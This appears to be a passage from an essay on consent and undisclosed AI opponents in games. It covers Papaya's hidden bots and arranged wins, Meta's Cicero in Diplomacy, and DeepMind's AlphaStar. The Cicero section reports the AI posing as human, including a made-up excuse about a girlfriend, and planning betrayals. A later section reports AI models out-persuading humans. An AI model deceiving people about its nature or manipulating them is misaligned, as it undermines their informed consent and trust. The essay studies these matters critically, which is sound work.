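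Bachar compares Papaya to Citadel, a financial group that acts as a market maker, ensuring that anyone who wants to trade shares can find someone to trade with. The comparison partly fits liquidity bots, which did spare customers a wait. But a tournament customer is paying in large part for the opponents, whereas someone buying a share gets the same thing whoever sells it. The comparison doesn't fit tailored bots at all, because supplying a missing opponent doesn't require deciding where the customer will finish.

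Dev's consent to the tailored tournaments was invalid on all the competing views about which mistakes cancel consent. Even someone who thinks that only mistakes about the nature of the act matter should accept that Dev agreed to enter a contest and didn't get one. Liquidity bots are a harder case. If Papaya set their scores without regard to Dev's, he was playing against a target, and better play still improved his chances. The lawyers writing for Mondaq say that bots that behave consistently and lose to better play are "just another opponent". On the narrower view, Dev might then have got the solitaire competition he paid for, although the company still had an undisclosed stake in it. On the deal-breaker view, the validity of his consent depends on whether he would have refused to play had he known.

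A notice that some opponents were bots, like the one British rules require, would have helped Dev. It would have helped Carla less, who doesn't mind playing against software. She would have read it, kept playing and still not known that Papaya sometimes decided her rank in advance.

### The two surveys

Skillz hired the economist Andreas Groehn to find out what players believed about their opponents and whether they cared. In April 2025 he first surveyed 400 people online who had played at least one of four games offered by Skillz and Papaya. He showed them a video advertisement for Solitaire Cash, and 45.8 per cent said they thought the game used only human players. He then showed them a mock app store description made up of four of Papaya's statements about fairness, skill and matching, and 60 per cent thought that all the players were human.

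Papaya objected that Groehn had no control group. Judge Cote replied that testing statements Papaya hadn't used would be "neither relevant nor illuminating". Tushnet thinks Cote misunderstood the purpose of a control. As a control, Groehn could have shown some people an advertisement that described how the game works but didn't mention the opponents. Without a control, nobody can tell how much of the 60 per cent was due to Papaya's wording and how much to what people would have assumed anyway.

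That gap matters a lot for false advertising, because Skillz had to show that Papaya's statements misled people. It matters less for consent, at least on an awareness-first theory, where the source of a mistake is irrelevant. The lawsuit had also been public for more than a year by April 2025, which may have made some respondents more suspicious than Papaya's customers were in 2021.

Papaya also complained that Groehn had surveyed past players rather than prospective ones, and that he had included too many men. Groehn removed men at random until their proportion matched that in a survey of Skillz's customers, and reported that the results did not change significantly.

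In the second survey, Groehn asked 500 people what they would do if they learned that some of their opponents in real-money games were bots and not, as they had thought, humans. He asked half of them how likely they were to continue playing and the other half how likely they were to stop. As a control, he asked the same people what they would do if they learned that they would have to wait an hour for their results.

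| Answer | On learning of bots | On learning of an hour's wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely or very unlikely to continue | 51.2% | 40.8% | 10.4 points |
| Likely or very likely to stop | 66.8% | 54.8% | 12.0 points |

DWO cites only the 66.8 per cent figure and describes it as the share of respondents who would stop playing. Only half the sample answered that version of the question, and many of the same people said they would probably stop if they had to wait an hour. People evidently find it easy to say in a survey that they would quit. Changing "continue" to "stop" in the question moved the answers by 14 to 16 points, more than the bots did. Tushnet suspects that surveys like this support only qualitative conclusions.

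The difference between bots and the wait is probably real. With about 250 people in each half, the average difference of 11 points has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 17 if the two answers are treated as independent. The interval would be narrower if, as seems likely, people who would quit over one are also more likely to quit over the other.

The difference of 10 to 12 points shows that these players found bots somewhat worse than an hour's delay. This is awkward for Papaya, because sparing customers a delay was its main justification for using bots. The difference doesn't measure the share of players for whom bots are a deal-breaker. An hour's wait is a serious nuisance in itself, so the subtraction leaves out people who would refuse both.

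Papaya had a better objection to the second survey. It argued that Groehn had measured how people react to learning that a company deliberately deceived them, not how they feel about bots. Groehn's question did describe opponents whom respondents had believed to be human. Ana might quit in anger at being deceived even though she would happily have entered a tournament honestly labelled from the start. On the deal-breaker view, only her attitude to the labelled tournament bears on whether she consented.

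Cote left the jury to weigh this objection. To settle it, someone would have to offer one group a tournament labelled as containing bots and another group the same tournament without the label, then count how many in each paid to enter. Still, Groehn's question comes closer to testing consent than the StarCraft players' ratings of their opponents did. Papaya also went to some trouble to make its bots look human, which suggests that it expected customers to mind playing against bots.

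Under the advertising statute, a false statement is material if it is likely to influence purchasing decisions. A statement can meet that test if knowing the truth would lead some customers to play less often or choose a competitor, even if few would refuse to play at all. A finding of materiality therefore doesn't establish that the falsehood was a deal-breaker for any particular player, so the verdict doesn't settle whether that player's consent was valid.

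### Whether players expected bots

Papaya argued that bots are so common in the industry that consumers "fully expect" them, and Bachar still calls them a standard in gaming. Cote found that the argument did not address the evidence that Papaya had deceived people and that they cared.

Some evidence suggests that hidden bots were not unusual. GamesBeat's *Skillz sues Papaya Gaming for defrauding players by using bots* reports that an earlier patent suit, which Skillz won against another competitor, AviaGames, also brought up evidence of bots in games that were supposed to be between people. Papaya accused Skillz of falsely advertising that it kept bots off its own platform. Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Defeats Papaya’s Counterclaims in Row Over Bots in Games* (2025) reports that this claim failed because Papaya couldn't show that the advertising had injured it. The failure therefore doesn't prove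 that the advertising was true.

But a practice can be common in an industry without customers knowing about it. According to Tushnet (2026), in *delay still defeats Lanham Act presumption of irreparable harm*, Voodoo, another company that Skillz has sued, advertised games against "real players" with "no bots allowed". Skillz disputes that the advertising was true. Companies make such promises because they think customers want human opponents and will believe they can have them, and the promises lead players to expect human opponents whether or not they are true.

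In the first survey, 60 per cent of respondents concluded from the description that all the players were human. The other 40 per cent did not, which slightly supports Papaya's case, though some of them may just have been unsure.

A customer who expected bots hadn't thereby agreed to play against them, just as poker players who suspect bots haven't. Some customers who suspected Papaya of using bots asked, and Papaya told them they were wrong. It can hardly rely on an expectation that it tried to dispel. Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* reports that Skillz also alleged that the rules of Papaya's promotions banned "robotic, mechanical or other forms of pre-programmed entry methods". A customer who read those rules would have had one more reason to think that everyone in the tournament was a person.

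### Why the court refused to ban bots

Skillz asked Cote to bar Papaya from using bots. She refused on 29 July 2026 because the wrong at issue was false advertising, not the use of bots itself. This fits the view that the wrong is deceiving players without their consent. A company that tells people they will play against its software, and how that software sets its scores, is offering a different product, which they can accept or decline.

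In practice, Papaya might not have been able to offer that product. Most American states let a company charge an entry fee for a contest of skill but not for a game of chance. App stores and payment companies had also required assurances that the games weren't gambling, which Papaya gave without mentioning its bots. Cote noted before the trial that a gambling platform has a stake in who wins, so disclosing the bots might have led to Papaya being classified, taxed and regulated as a gambling business.

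This became important when the court considered damages. Papaya said that Skillz's expert should have considered a scenario in which Papaya kept its bots and removed only the false statements. Cote answered that this scenario was impossible, because Papaya could not have entered the market with bots while truthfully describing what it was doing. The law therefore doesn't forbid disclosed bots, but on the court's findings Papaya's business depended on nobody knowing about them.

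Cote also refused to order Papaya to spend six months showing every user a notice that it had once used bots and denied it. She reasoned that nobody had shown how many current users had seen the false advertising, that more than two years had passed, and that the proposed wording would promote Skillz. These are sensible reasons for not interrupting new customers, but former customers are left to find out from the news that they may have lost money in fixed tournaments. *To Our Players* (Bachar, 2026), the company's letter to players after the verdict, says that fairness and skill are "at the center of our platform" and never mentions bots.

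### Whether players could leave

Papaya's customers were free to exit in the sense that they could delete the app, but they had little chance of discovering a reason to leave. Skillz alleged that Papaya, unlike Skillz, gave players no way to chat with each other or look up an opponent's past games (Tushnet, 2024, *“fair and skill-based” may falsely imply absence of bots in online gaming*). If so, a suspicious customer could do little except ask the company, which would tell her that it had no bots.

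Arranged wins went further, because they interfered with the evidence people normally use to decide when to stop. Suppose Dev plans to quit after five losses in a row. Each tournament costs $10, and third place pays $15. If Papaya puts him in third place after every fourth loss, he spends $50 on every five tournaments, gets $15 back and never loses five in a row. He is free to leave at any time and his rule is sensible, but Papaya has prevented it from ever taking effect.

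An arranged win leads Dev to believe, falsely, that he is good enough to beat some of the others. If Papaya had instead credited him with $15 and called it a bonus, he would have known that he was still losing. The win therefore differs from the gifts businesses often give to keep customers, even if Papaya's only aim was, as Bachar says, to make the games more entertaining. A pool hustler creates the same false belief when he deliberately loses a few games to keep a stranger at the table.

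Cote determined the purpose of the arranged wins, but not how many people kept playing because of them. Papaya's damages expert testified that the number of tournaments fell by only 20 per cent after the company stopped using bots. Cote inferred from this that Papaya was still benefiting from the customers it had attracted by deception. The limited drop also suggests that many people would have kept playing without arranged wins, at least once there were enough humans to play against.

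Papaya admits that it closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicion about bots. Its chief technology officer said that one of the players "smells like trouble". An employee also criticised a customer service representative for keeping open the account of someone who had complained about bots and asked for a refund. Closing an account doesn't trap its owner, but it can discourage others from voicing suspicion, and so keep the remaining players from learning what they would need to know. Two closures are few among millions of customers, and the removal of Facebook posts probably did more to keep people uninformed.

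Other players who complained about bots asked Papaya to close their accounts because they had come to believe, despite the denials, that they were playing software. Players who accepted the denials didn't have that reason to leave, so their staying doesn't show consent.

### The players' suit against AviaGames

Skillz's victory does not establish what a company owes the players it deceived. Some AviaGames customers have raised that question in a lawsuit, alleging that the company led them to believe they were playing people for money but matched them against bots. AviaGames wanted to take the dispute to private arbitration under its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2025 that the players could stay in court, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026.

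The arbitration dispute raises a smaller version of the consent problem. The players accepted the terms of service when they joined, but if their allegations are true, they misunderstood what game the terms governed. Someone who thinks she is joining contests between customers may see little need for a court, because she doesn't expect the company to be her opponent. The arbitration rulings decide only where the players can bring their claims, not whether AviaGames did what they allege.

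## Cicero: an unannounced AI in a game of negotiation

Papaya hid its bots to make money and lied to customers who asked about them. Researchers at Meta also hid a program, Cicero, from the people playing against it, but they did so for a scientific study and told the players afterward. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, so it could talk its opponents into trusting it, which no poker bot can do with bets alone.

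### The game and the test

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. On each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all submit their orders at once. A unit generally can't dislodge another of equal strength, so players need their rivals' units to support their attacks, and they spend much of the game bargaining for that support. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Meta's paper on Cicero, explains that players may discuss anything and that no agreement is binding. Ana can therefore promise to support Ben's move into Belgium and attack him on the same turn.

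The paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues covers 40 games that Cicero played against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. They were part of a league on the website webDiplomacy that allows five minutes for each round of talks and hides usernames during play. The seven players in each game share 100 per cent of the score, so the average is about 14 per cent. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent and its opponents 12.4 per cent.

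Cicero's planning module predicts what each player will do and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model, which Meta trained on nearly 13 million messages from earlier games on the site, turns those plans into messages. Filters then discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would leave Cicero worse off.

No message sent during the games showed that a player believed Cicero was a machine. After one game, a player said in a chat that one of the game's accounts might be a bot. The lack of other such messages is fairly weak evidence that nobody else suspected, since a player who did might have kept quiet or been too busy to say so. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

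### What Meta told the players

webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI. According to section A.4 of the supplement, nobody explicitly told the players that an AI was taking part in their particular game.

The site's statement is a general notice, like the one British rules require for house bots, but it is less helpful because someone who reads that certain modes include AI could reasonably conclude that the others don't. Players learn from it that researchers use the site, which has some value, but reading it doesn't mean they have agreed to face an AI in this league.

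Meta did have the site's cooperation. In Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, one of webDiplomacy's owners praised the company for rebuilding the site's dated interface. So Cicero played with permission, unlike the bot Ben runs on a poker site that bans bots. But a site's owner can't consent on behalf of the people who will play against the program.

The researchers didn't tell players that an AI was in the game for two reasons. They wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as human among people who weren't looking for a machine. They also expected players who knew about it to try to identify it and then be biased for or against cooperating with it. In an earlier experiment with a version of Diplomacy that allows no talking, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

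The first reason rules out telling players that Cicero is in their particular game, because players who had been told couldn't show whether unsuspecting people notice an AI. This explains why the researchers wanted to proceed without consent, but it doesn't mean that the players consented. It also means that the researchers intended players to mistake Cicero for a person.

The second reason is stronger than any a poker site could give for hiding an AI. Libratus could play openly because a balanced strategy in a two-player game holds up even against an opponent who knows it. In Diplomacy, six people who know which power is the machine can agree to destroy it first, and good play may not save it. The results would then have measured people's attitude to machines as well as Cicero's skill.

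This reason implies that players would have acted differently if they had known, but not that they would have refused to play. Carla might have been delighted to play against the AI and attacked it at once, while Dev might have looked for another game. On the deal-breaker view, only Dev's consent is invalid. Nobody asked the 82 players beforehand whether they would refuse to play against an AI.

The researchers could have asked everyone in the league to accept an AI in some unspecified games, roughly as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. Players would still have tried to identify the AI, which would have made the results harder to interpret, but those who took part would have agreed to play with one.

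### What telling players afterwards can repair

After the experiments, the researchers told all the participants that they had played against an AI. They asked the players for consent to publish their interactions with Cicero and gave them ways to contact the research team directly.

The players' consent to publication was genuine because they were asked beforehand, knew by then that Cicero was an AI, and could refuse. But its scope was narrow. The reported averages cover all 82 opponents, so refusing apparently let a player keep her messages from being published but didn't remove her defeats from the results.

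Telling the players also ended their false belief. Dev could complain, reconsider how well he reads people, or stop using the site.

Neither step creates consent to the games already played, because consent has to come before the game. Suppose Ben borrows Ana's bicycle without asking, and when he tells her the next day, she says she doesn't mind. Her answer suggests that she would have lent it to him, and it may settle the matter between them. But he didn't have her permission when he took it, and if she had minded, he could only have apologised. Similarly, players who were happy to have their messages published were probably not much troubled by having played Cicero, though people may be more relaxed about a game that is over, especially if they like the idea of appearing in the journal *Science*.

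When players were told also mattered. If people held the other six seats in every game, the 82 opponents filled 240 seats, an average of about three each. A player told about Cicero after her first game could have declined the rest. The researchers presumably waited because word would have spread through the league, which is a sensible reason, but waiting meant some people kept playing an opponent they might have refused.

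The players mostly stood to lose a few evenings and a place in the league, so any wrong was much smaller than Papaya's. That is a reason to judge the researchers leniently, but it doesn't affect whether Dev consented.

### Broken promises and a false identity

Cicero's opponents were exposed to deception within the game and about who was playing it. Anyone who plays Diplomacy accepts that allies may break their promises, but agreeing to play does not mean accepting that an ally may be software posing as a person.

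*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, describes an exchange that shows the difference. Cicero's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. If Ben invented that excuse, he would hardly be breaking the spirit of a game in which players may say anything, but when Cicero gave it, it supported the false belief that Cicero was human.

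Cicero could have produced the excuse without anyone planning it, since a language model trained on people's chat tends to make the kind of excuses people make. But the researchers did intend players to believe Cicero was a person, and they are responsible for that.

The false identity can also affect whether the broken promises were permitted. If Dev would have refused to play a machine, he permitted only the people he thought he was playing to betray him. His permission then doesn't cover Cicero's betrayals, just as a poker player's permission doesn't cover the bluffs of a secret bot.

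### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero achieved its results while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues examined the game records and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero arranged the betrayal before making the promise.

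The defence depends on how Cicero writes its messages. Cicero bases each one on the moves it currently plans for the turn, and it recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message. A promise can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it and contradict the plan a minute later. MetaAI_Official, the team's account for answering questions on Reddit, wrote that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but does not intentionally lie.

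*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that one could read the whole North Sea exchange as a series of sincere changes of plan. It calls this reading absurd and argues that what matters is whether Cicero's words and moves together mislead the other player. This seems right. A plan that may not last until the next message is barely an intention, so checking whether Cicero's messages match its plans is a weak test of honesty.

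But the dispute makes little difference to whether England's player had consented. She had accepted that France might plot against her, and it would be odd if her permission covered a planned betrayal but not an unplanned one. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs for some purpose other than truth, which covers both permitted and forbidden deception. Their evidence therefore counts against Meta's description of Cicero more than against Cicero's treatment of England. The LessWrong essay draws a similar distinction, calling lies in a game that rewards them banal at worst and explaining them away terrible safety practice. According to the Taipei Times (2024), Meta didn't contest the deceptions when Agence France-Presse asked about them, and replied that Cicero was purely a research project, with models trained only to play Diplomacy.

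The claim of honesty would matter a great deal if players had relied on it. Suppose an organiser announces that one of the powers is an AI that never betrays its allies, so Ana leaves her border undefended. If the AI then attacks her, the organiser has misled her about the terms of the game, even though the same attack by Ben would be ordinary play. In 2022 no players could have relied on the claim during a game, because they didn't know Cicero was playing.

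### Playing Cicero with notice

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games and told every player beforehand that a computer was playing. They paid players at least $70 for a game of about three hours and let them withdraw at any time. Two to four people joined each game, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. The players had to guess which opponents were software and mark each message they sent or received as truthful or not.

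Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. The margin is still substantial, and Cicero also finished with more supply centres than people did in each of the seven starting positions.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. They used an F-score, which combines the share of bots that players spotted with the share of accusations that were correct. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game, where 1 is perfect. However, about two thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so someone who called every opponent a bot would score about 0.8 on the usual calculation. Players may therefore have improved partly because they realised how many bots there were. The result doesn't establish that someone could pick out a single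 machine among six opponents, which was the situation in 2022.

The players' messages are more informative:

| | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that the recipient marked as a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% | not measured |
| Messages followed by a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

People thought Cicero lied twice as often as other people did, although it broke its commitments about half as often. Only about half of the broken commitments detected by the software were real, so the figures in the middle row are rough. People marked about 5 per cent of their own messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to each other (45 messages). *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (USC Viterbi, 2024), the University of Southern California's summary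 of the study, reports that people lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as an AI.

This supports the Meta team's second reason for not telling players about the AI, since people who knew about it apparently treated it worse than they treated each other. But some of their distrust may have arisen because Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its own plans, and players could easily have mistaken this confusion for dishonesty.

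The 2024 games also show that much of the research was possible with consent. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured Cicero's skill, reliability and persuasiveness without hiding its presence. They couldn't learn whether it would fool people who suspected nothing, so that finding was the main thing Meta gained by not telling players about Cicero.

### How talk differs from betting

A poker bluff works the same way whoever makes it, since Ana only has to weigh the odds. In Diplomacy, Ben's promise works only if Ana trusts him, and he earns that trust over an hour or two by keeping smaller promises, sharing information and being pleasant company.

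This makes it harder for a deceiver to be open about his methods. Ben can announce that one in three of his bets is a bluff and still make the same profit, but if he announced that he breaks one in three of his promises, Ana could ally with somebody else. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, told Vice that lies are a poor strategy and that Cicero did better without them. The best players may betray an ally only once in a game, which makes the betrayal more effective.

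Talk also lets players appeal to sympathy. Suppose Ben writes near the end of a long game that he has had an awful week, is exhausted and would be grateful if Ana didn't eliminate him tonight. She might spare him out of kindness. If he made it up, some players would call it shabby and others would admire it, but she knew that a person could lie about such things. If a program sends the same message, the appeal is false in a way she had no reason to consider, because a program can't be exhausted. A poker bot's bet means the same as a person's, but many of the things people say to win sympathy can be true only if a person says them. Knowing whether an opponent is software therefore matters more to a Diplomacy player than to a poker player.

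Fatigue also affects the two sides unequally. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, observes that AI systems have unlimited social stamina, have no reputation to worry about, and can draft many replies and send the most persuasive. Poker programs don't get tired either, but an exhausted poker player can fold and wait for the next hand, while a Diplomacy player who is too tired to answer messages loses her allies.

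Ana knows roughly what she has agreed to in poker because the rules list the possible moves. The rules of Diplomacy don't list what players may say, and nobody has written down the limits of her consent. She has surely agreed to hear false promises about Belgium, but probably not to have an opponent draw out her home address. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) warns that deceptive game characters may win players' trust and obtain personal information, creating a risk that outlasts the game. Human players could do this too, but a company could run the same friendly character in thousands of games and keep everything people told it.

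### Whether AI now has the advantage in talk

Cicero won mainly through its planning. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of it play each other with different abilities to communicate, and the most helpful ability added only about 0.2 supply centres, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia. But Cicero's language model was small and dates from 2022, so its weakness in talk is little evidence of what a program built today could do.

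In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders, except for ordinary survey workers, could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

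| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

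The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. In September 2026, the researchers questioned people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

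These figures don't transfer directly to Diplomacy. The participants had no reason to think their partner wanted to defeat them, whereas a Diplomacy player knows that every ally is also a rival. The participants also heard facts about policy that they couldn't easily check, while Ana and her opponents all see the same board. Long, fact-filled messages would be less useful in Diplomacy, and with five minutes per round Ana might not read them. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced negotiators, whom they didn't test, might do better than the human persuaders in their study.

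Speed is probably an advantage in Diplomacy too, because a faster player can exchange more messages. At the debaters' pace, Ana could write about three messages in a five-minute round, fewer than one for each of her six opponents, while a program could negotiate with all six at once. Even Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in the 2024 games, while the people sent about 107. A good Diplomacy program built today could well have an advantage in negotiation, although nobody has shown it with this experiment. An organiser who wanted a closer contest could limit the length and speed of the program's messages, much as DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act.

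The strongest argument so far for requiring the two sides to be comparable is that one may be much more persuasive than the other. Libratus could take a player's chips, but it couldn't influence her judgement about whether to keep playing. A persuasive opponent might talk Ana into staying in a game she wants to leave, or into revealing things she would rather keep private. Knowing that her opponent is persuasive may not protect her completely. But the danger depends on what the AI can talk about, and if it could discuss only armies and fleets, it could do her little harm beyond beating her. Limiting what the AI may say therefore seems better than requiring it to be no more persuasive than she is. Software can also help the weaker side, if the players agree to allow it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a method that uses Cicero's estimates of each position to flag offers that are too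 good to be true.

### Leaving a game midway

A poker player can leave a cash table after any hand and the others carry on, but a Diplomacy player who leaves halfway through spoils the game for people who have done nothing wrong. Her units stop receiving orders, her allies lose the support they were counting on, and whichever neighbour reaches her supply centres first benefits most.

The league scored games by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing the points in proportion to the squares. Suppose one power is out, Ana and Ben have 8 centres each, Dev has 6, and the other three players have 4 each. If the game ended now, Ana would get 64 out of 212, or 30 per cent. Now suppose Dev leaves because he realises that another player is a machine, and Ben takes all 6 of his centres. Ben's share rises from 30 to 64 per cent, and Ana's falls to 21 per cent although she hasn't lost a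 centre.

Dev may be entitled to leave, since people can withdraw consent, but he would be letting down players like Ana, and a considerate person might stay for that reason alone. His staying would then be poor evidence that he is content to play against the AI. Telling players about an AI is therefore much more useful before the first move than halfway through. The organiser could reduce the problem by letting a program take over Dev's seat, but the remaining players would have to agree to that too.

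## AlphaStar: players who opted in without being told which opponent was the AI

Meta could have asked Cicero's opponents beforehand to accept an AI in some unspecified games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had run such a test three years earlier. In the summer of 2019, its program AlphaStar played ranked matches of StarCraft II on the game's public ladder, which rates players and pairs them with others of similar strength. It played only people who had agreed to the possibility of facing it, and nobody told them which matches it was in.

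### The 2019 test

In these matches, two players each build a base, gather resources and raise an army. Each sees only what their own units can see, so one player can show the other a few foot soldiers while building aircraft elsewhere. The rules allow this, and a player who falls for it has no more reason to complain than a poker player who folds to a bluff.

DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced the test on 10 July 2019, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. A window in the game offered players an opt-in button, and they could change their choice at any time from a menu. Blizzard told them in its announcement, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, that several experimental versions of AlphaStar would play a small number of games in Europe. The usual matchmaking would choose its opponents, and the games would affect players' ratings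 as normal. DeepMind would publish recordings of the matches but would not train AlphaStar on them. Blizzard declined to say exactly when or how often the program would play.

DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to remain anonymous so that people would use their usual mix of strategies and all matches would have the same conditions. Meta had a similar reason for not telling Cicero's opponents that they were playing an AI, but DeepMind told players its reason before they played.

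AlphaStar beat two professionals in all ten games of a private test in December 2018, and critics objected that it had superhuman speed and precision. In response, DeepMind limited it on the ladder to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a movable window, much as a person does. It also took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) concede in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in such matches. They quote a professional, Dario Wünsch, who found AlphaStar's play very fair, though he had advised the team and is one of the paper's authors.

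DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training, playing each of the game's three races (its playable factions):

| Version | Games with each race | Standing among ranked players |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate human games | 30 | Above 84% |
| After 27 days of playing other versions of itself | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days | 30 | Top 0.15% |

The last version of AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. It was the first program to do so, but it was not the best player in the world.

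Some players worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that they noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games over a similar period, then watched recordings and saw actions that would be almost impossible for a person. DeepMind halted the second round of testing because of this, and afterwards switched accounts regularly. The players had no grounds to complain about the switching, since they had agreed not to be told which opponent was the AI. They also did nothing wrong by guessing, because they hadn't promised not to.

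Anonymity probably also helped AlphaStar achieve its rank, because opponents could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

### What the button achieved

An operator that hides its use of AI opponents can't know which customers would refuse to play against them. The opt-in button let players decide for themselves, so Dev could decline and Carla could accept without explaining why. Anyone who opted in had agreed that their opponent might be an AI, which could otherwise have been a deal-breaker.

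Most players opted in, whereas most respondents to the survey in the Papaya case said they would probably quit over bots. This difference somewhat supports Papaya's objection that the survey had measured anger at being deceived. But StarCraft players had no money at stake, and many must have liked the idea of playing against a famous program, so their choice doesn't show that Papaya's customers would also have agreed.

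The announcement was vaguer about the odds. AlphaStar played about 360 games, and the European server had about 90,000 ranked players. If a majority of those opted in, fewer than one in a hundred of them ever met it. The strongest players were much more likely to meet it. The top 0.5 per cent is about 450 people, and if 300 of them opted in and shared the last version's 90 games, there were three games for every ten players. The announcement's phrase "a small number of games" was true, but it described an average player's chances much better than a leading player's. This hardly matters when only ranking points are at stake, but a player with money at stake would need the odds for the tables she actually joins.

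### Authorised deception in research

Medical researchers and psychologists have discussed a similar arrangement for decades. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, describes an experiment on aggression very close to the problem of hidden bots. The psychologist Don Cherek told volunteers that they were earning points at a computer and that another person at a second computer occasionally stole some. They could steal points back, protect their own or keep earning. There was no other person, and the volunteer's own computer subtracted the points.

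Wendler, who works on research ethics at the US National Institutes of Health, observes that a review board would probably think it didn't matter that the opponent was a computer. But a volunteer might object to computer games on religious grounds, and she would have no reason to mention it, because Cherek had told her she was playing a person. Likewise, Dev has no reason to mention any objection to playing against bots at a table where one is hidden.

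Wendler proposes "second-order consent", in which volunteers agree to being deceived without learning what the deception is. He sets four conditions:

- The study must be valuable enough to justify deception, and no effective honest alternative may be feasible.
- Researchers may not deceive volunteers about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, such as risks or discomfort.
- They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of the research.
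- They must tell volunteers before enrolment that the study uses deception.

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, call this authorised deception. In their sample consent form, the investigators tell participants that they have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent committee has confirmed that the form accurately describes the major risks and benefits, and that they will explain afterwards. They argue that an explanation afterwards is not enough by itself, because it doesn't cancel the violation any more than compensation cancels negligence.

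AlphaStar's test was more open than authorised deception requires, because the StarCraft players knew exactly what DeepMind would hide. Under authorised deception, a volunteer may read only that "certain aspects" are false, and has to trust the committee that none of them would matter to her.

On Wendler's account, DeepMind may not have deceived the players who opted in. He counts silence as deception when people's background assumptions would lead them to a false belief, a broader definition than Dougherty's. But he excludes drug trials in which patients know they may receive a placebo. A patient who has been warned should remain uncertain, and if she decides she is taking the real drug, she is guessing. Similarly, a StarCraft player who had opted in and felt sure her opponent was human was guessing, though she was very likely to be right. If AlphaStar had typed "I'm a student from Lyon",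 it would have given her a false reason to be sure, and she had agreed only to not being told which opponent was the AI.

### Whether warnings put people off or change results

Researchers worry that people who expect deception will be suspicious and behave unnaturally, or will refuse to take part. Miller and colleagues found little evidence of either, but little evidence was available.

Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students that they would receive painful electric shocks. They warned one group beforehand that experimenters occasionally use deception. The warned students reported as much anxiety as the others, and their pulse and breathing were no different. The warning was weak, though, since it didn't say that this experiment was deceptive. Wiener and Erker tested a stronger warning with 68 students, who judged responsibility for a rape from a trial transcript. Some of the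 students were misinformed about the verdict. Half had read that they "may be purposefully misinformed", and their judgements did not differ from the others'. With only 34 students in each half, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Psychology students also tend to expect deception, so those who read no warning may have been suspicious anyway.

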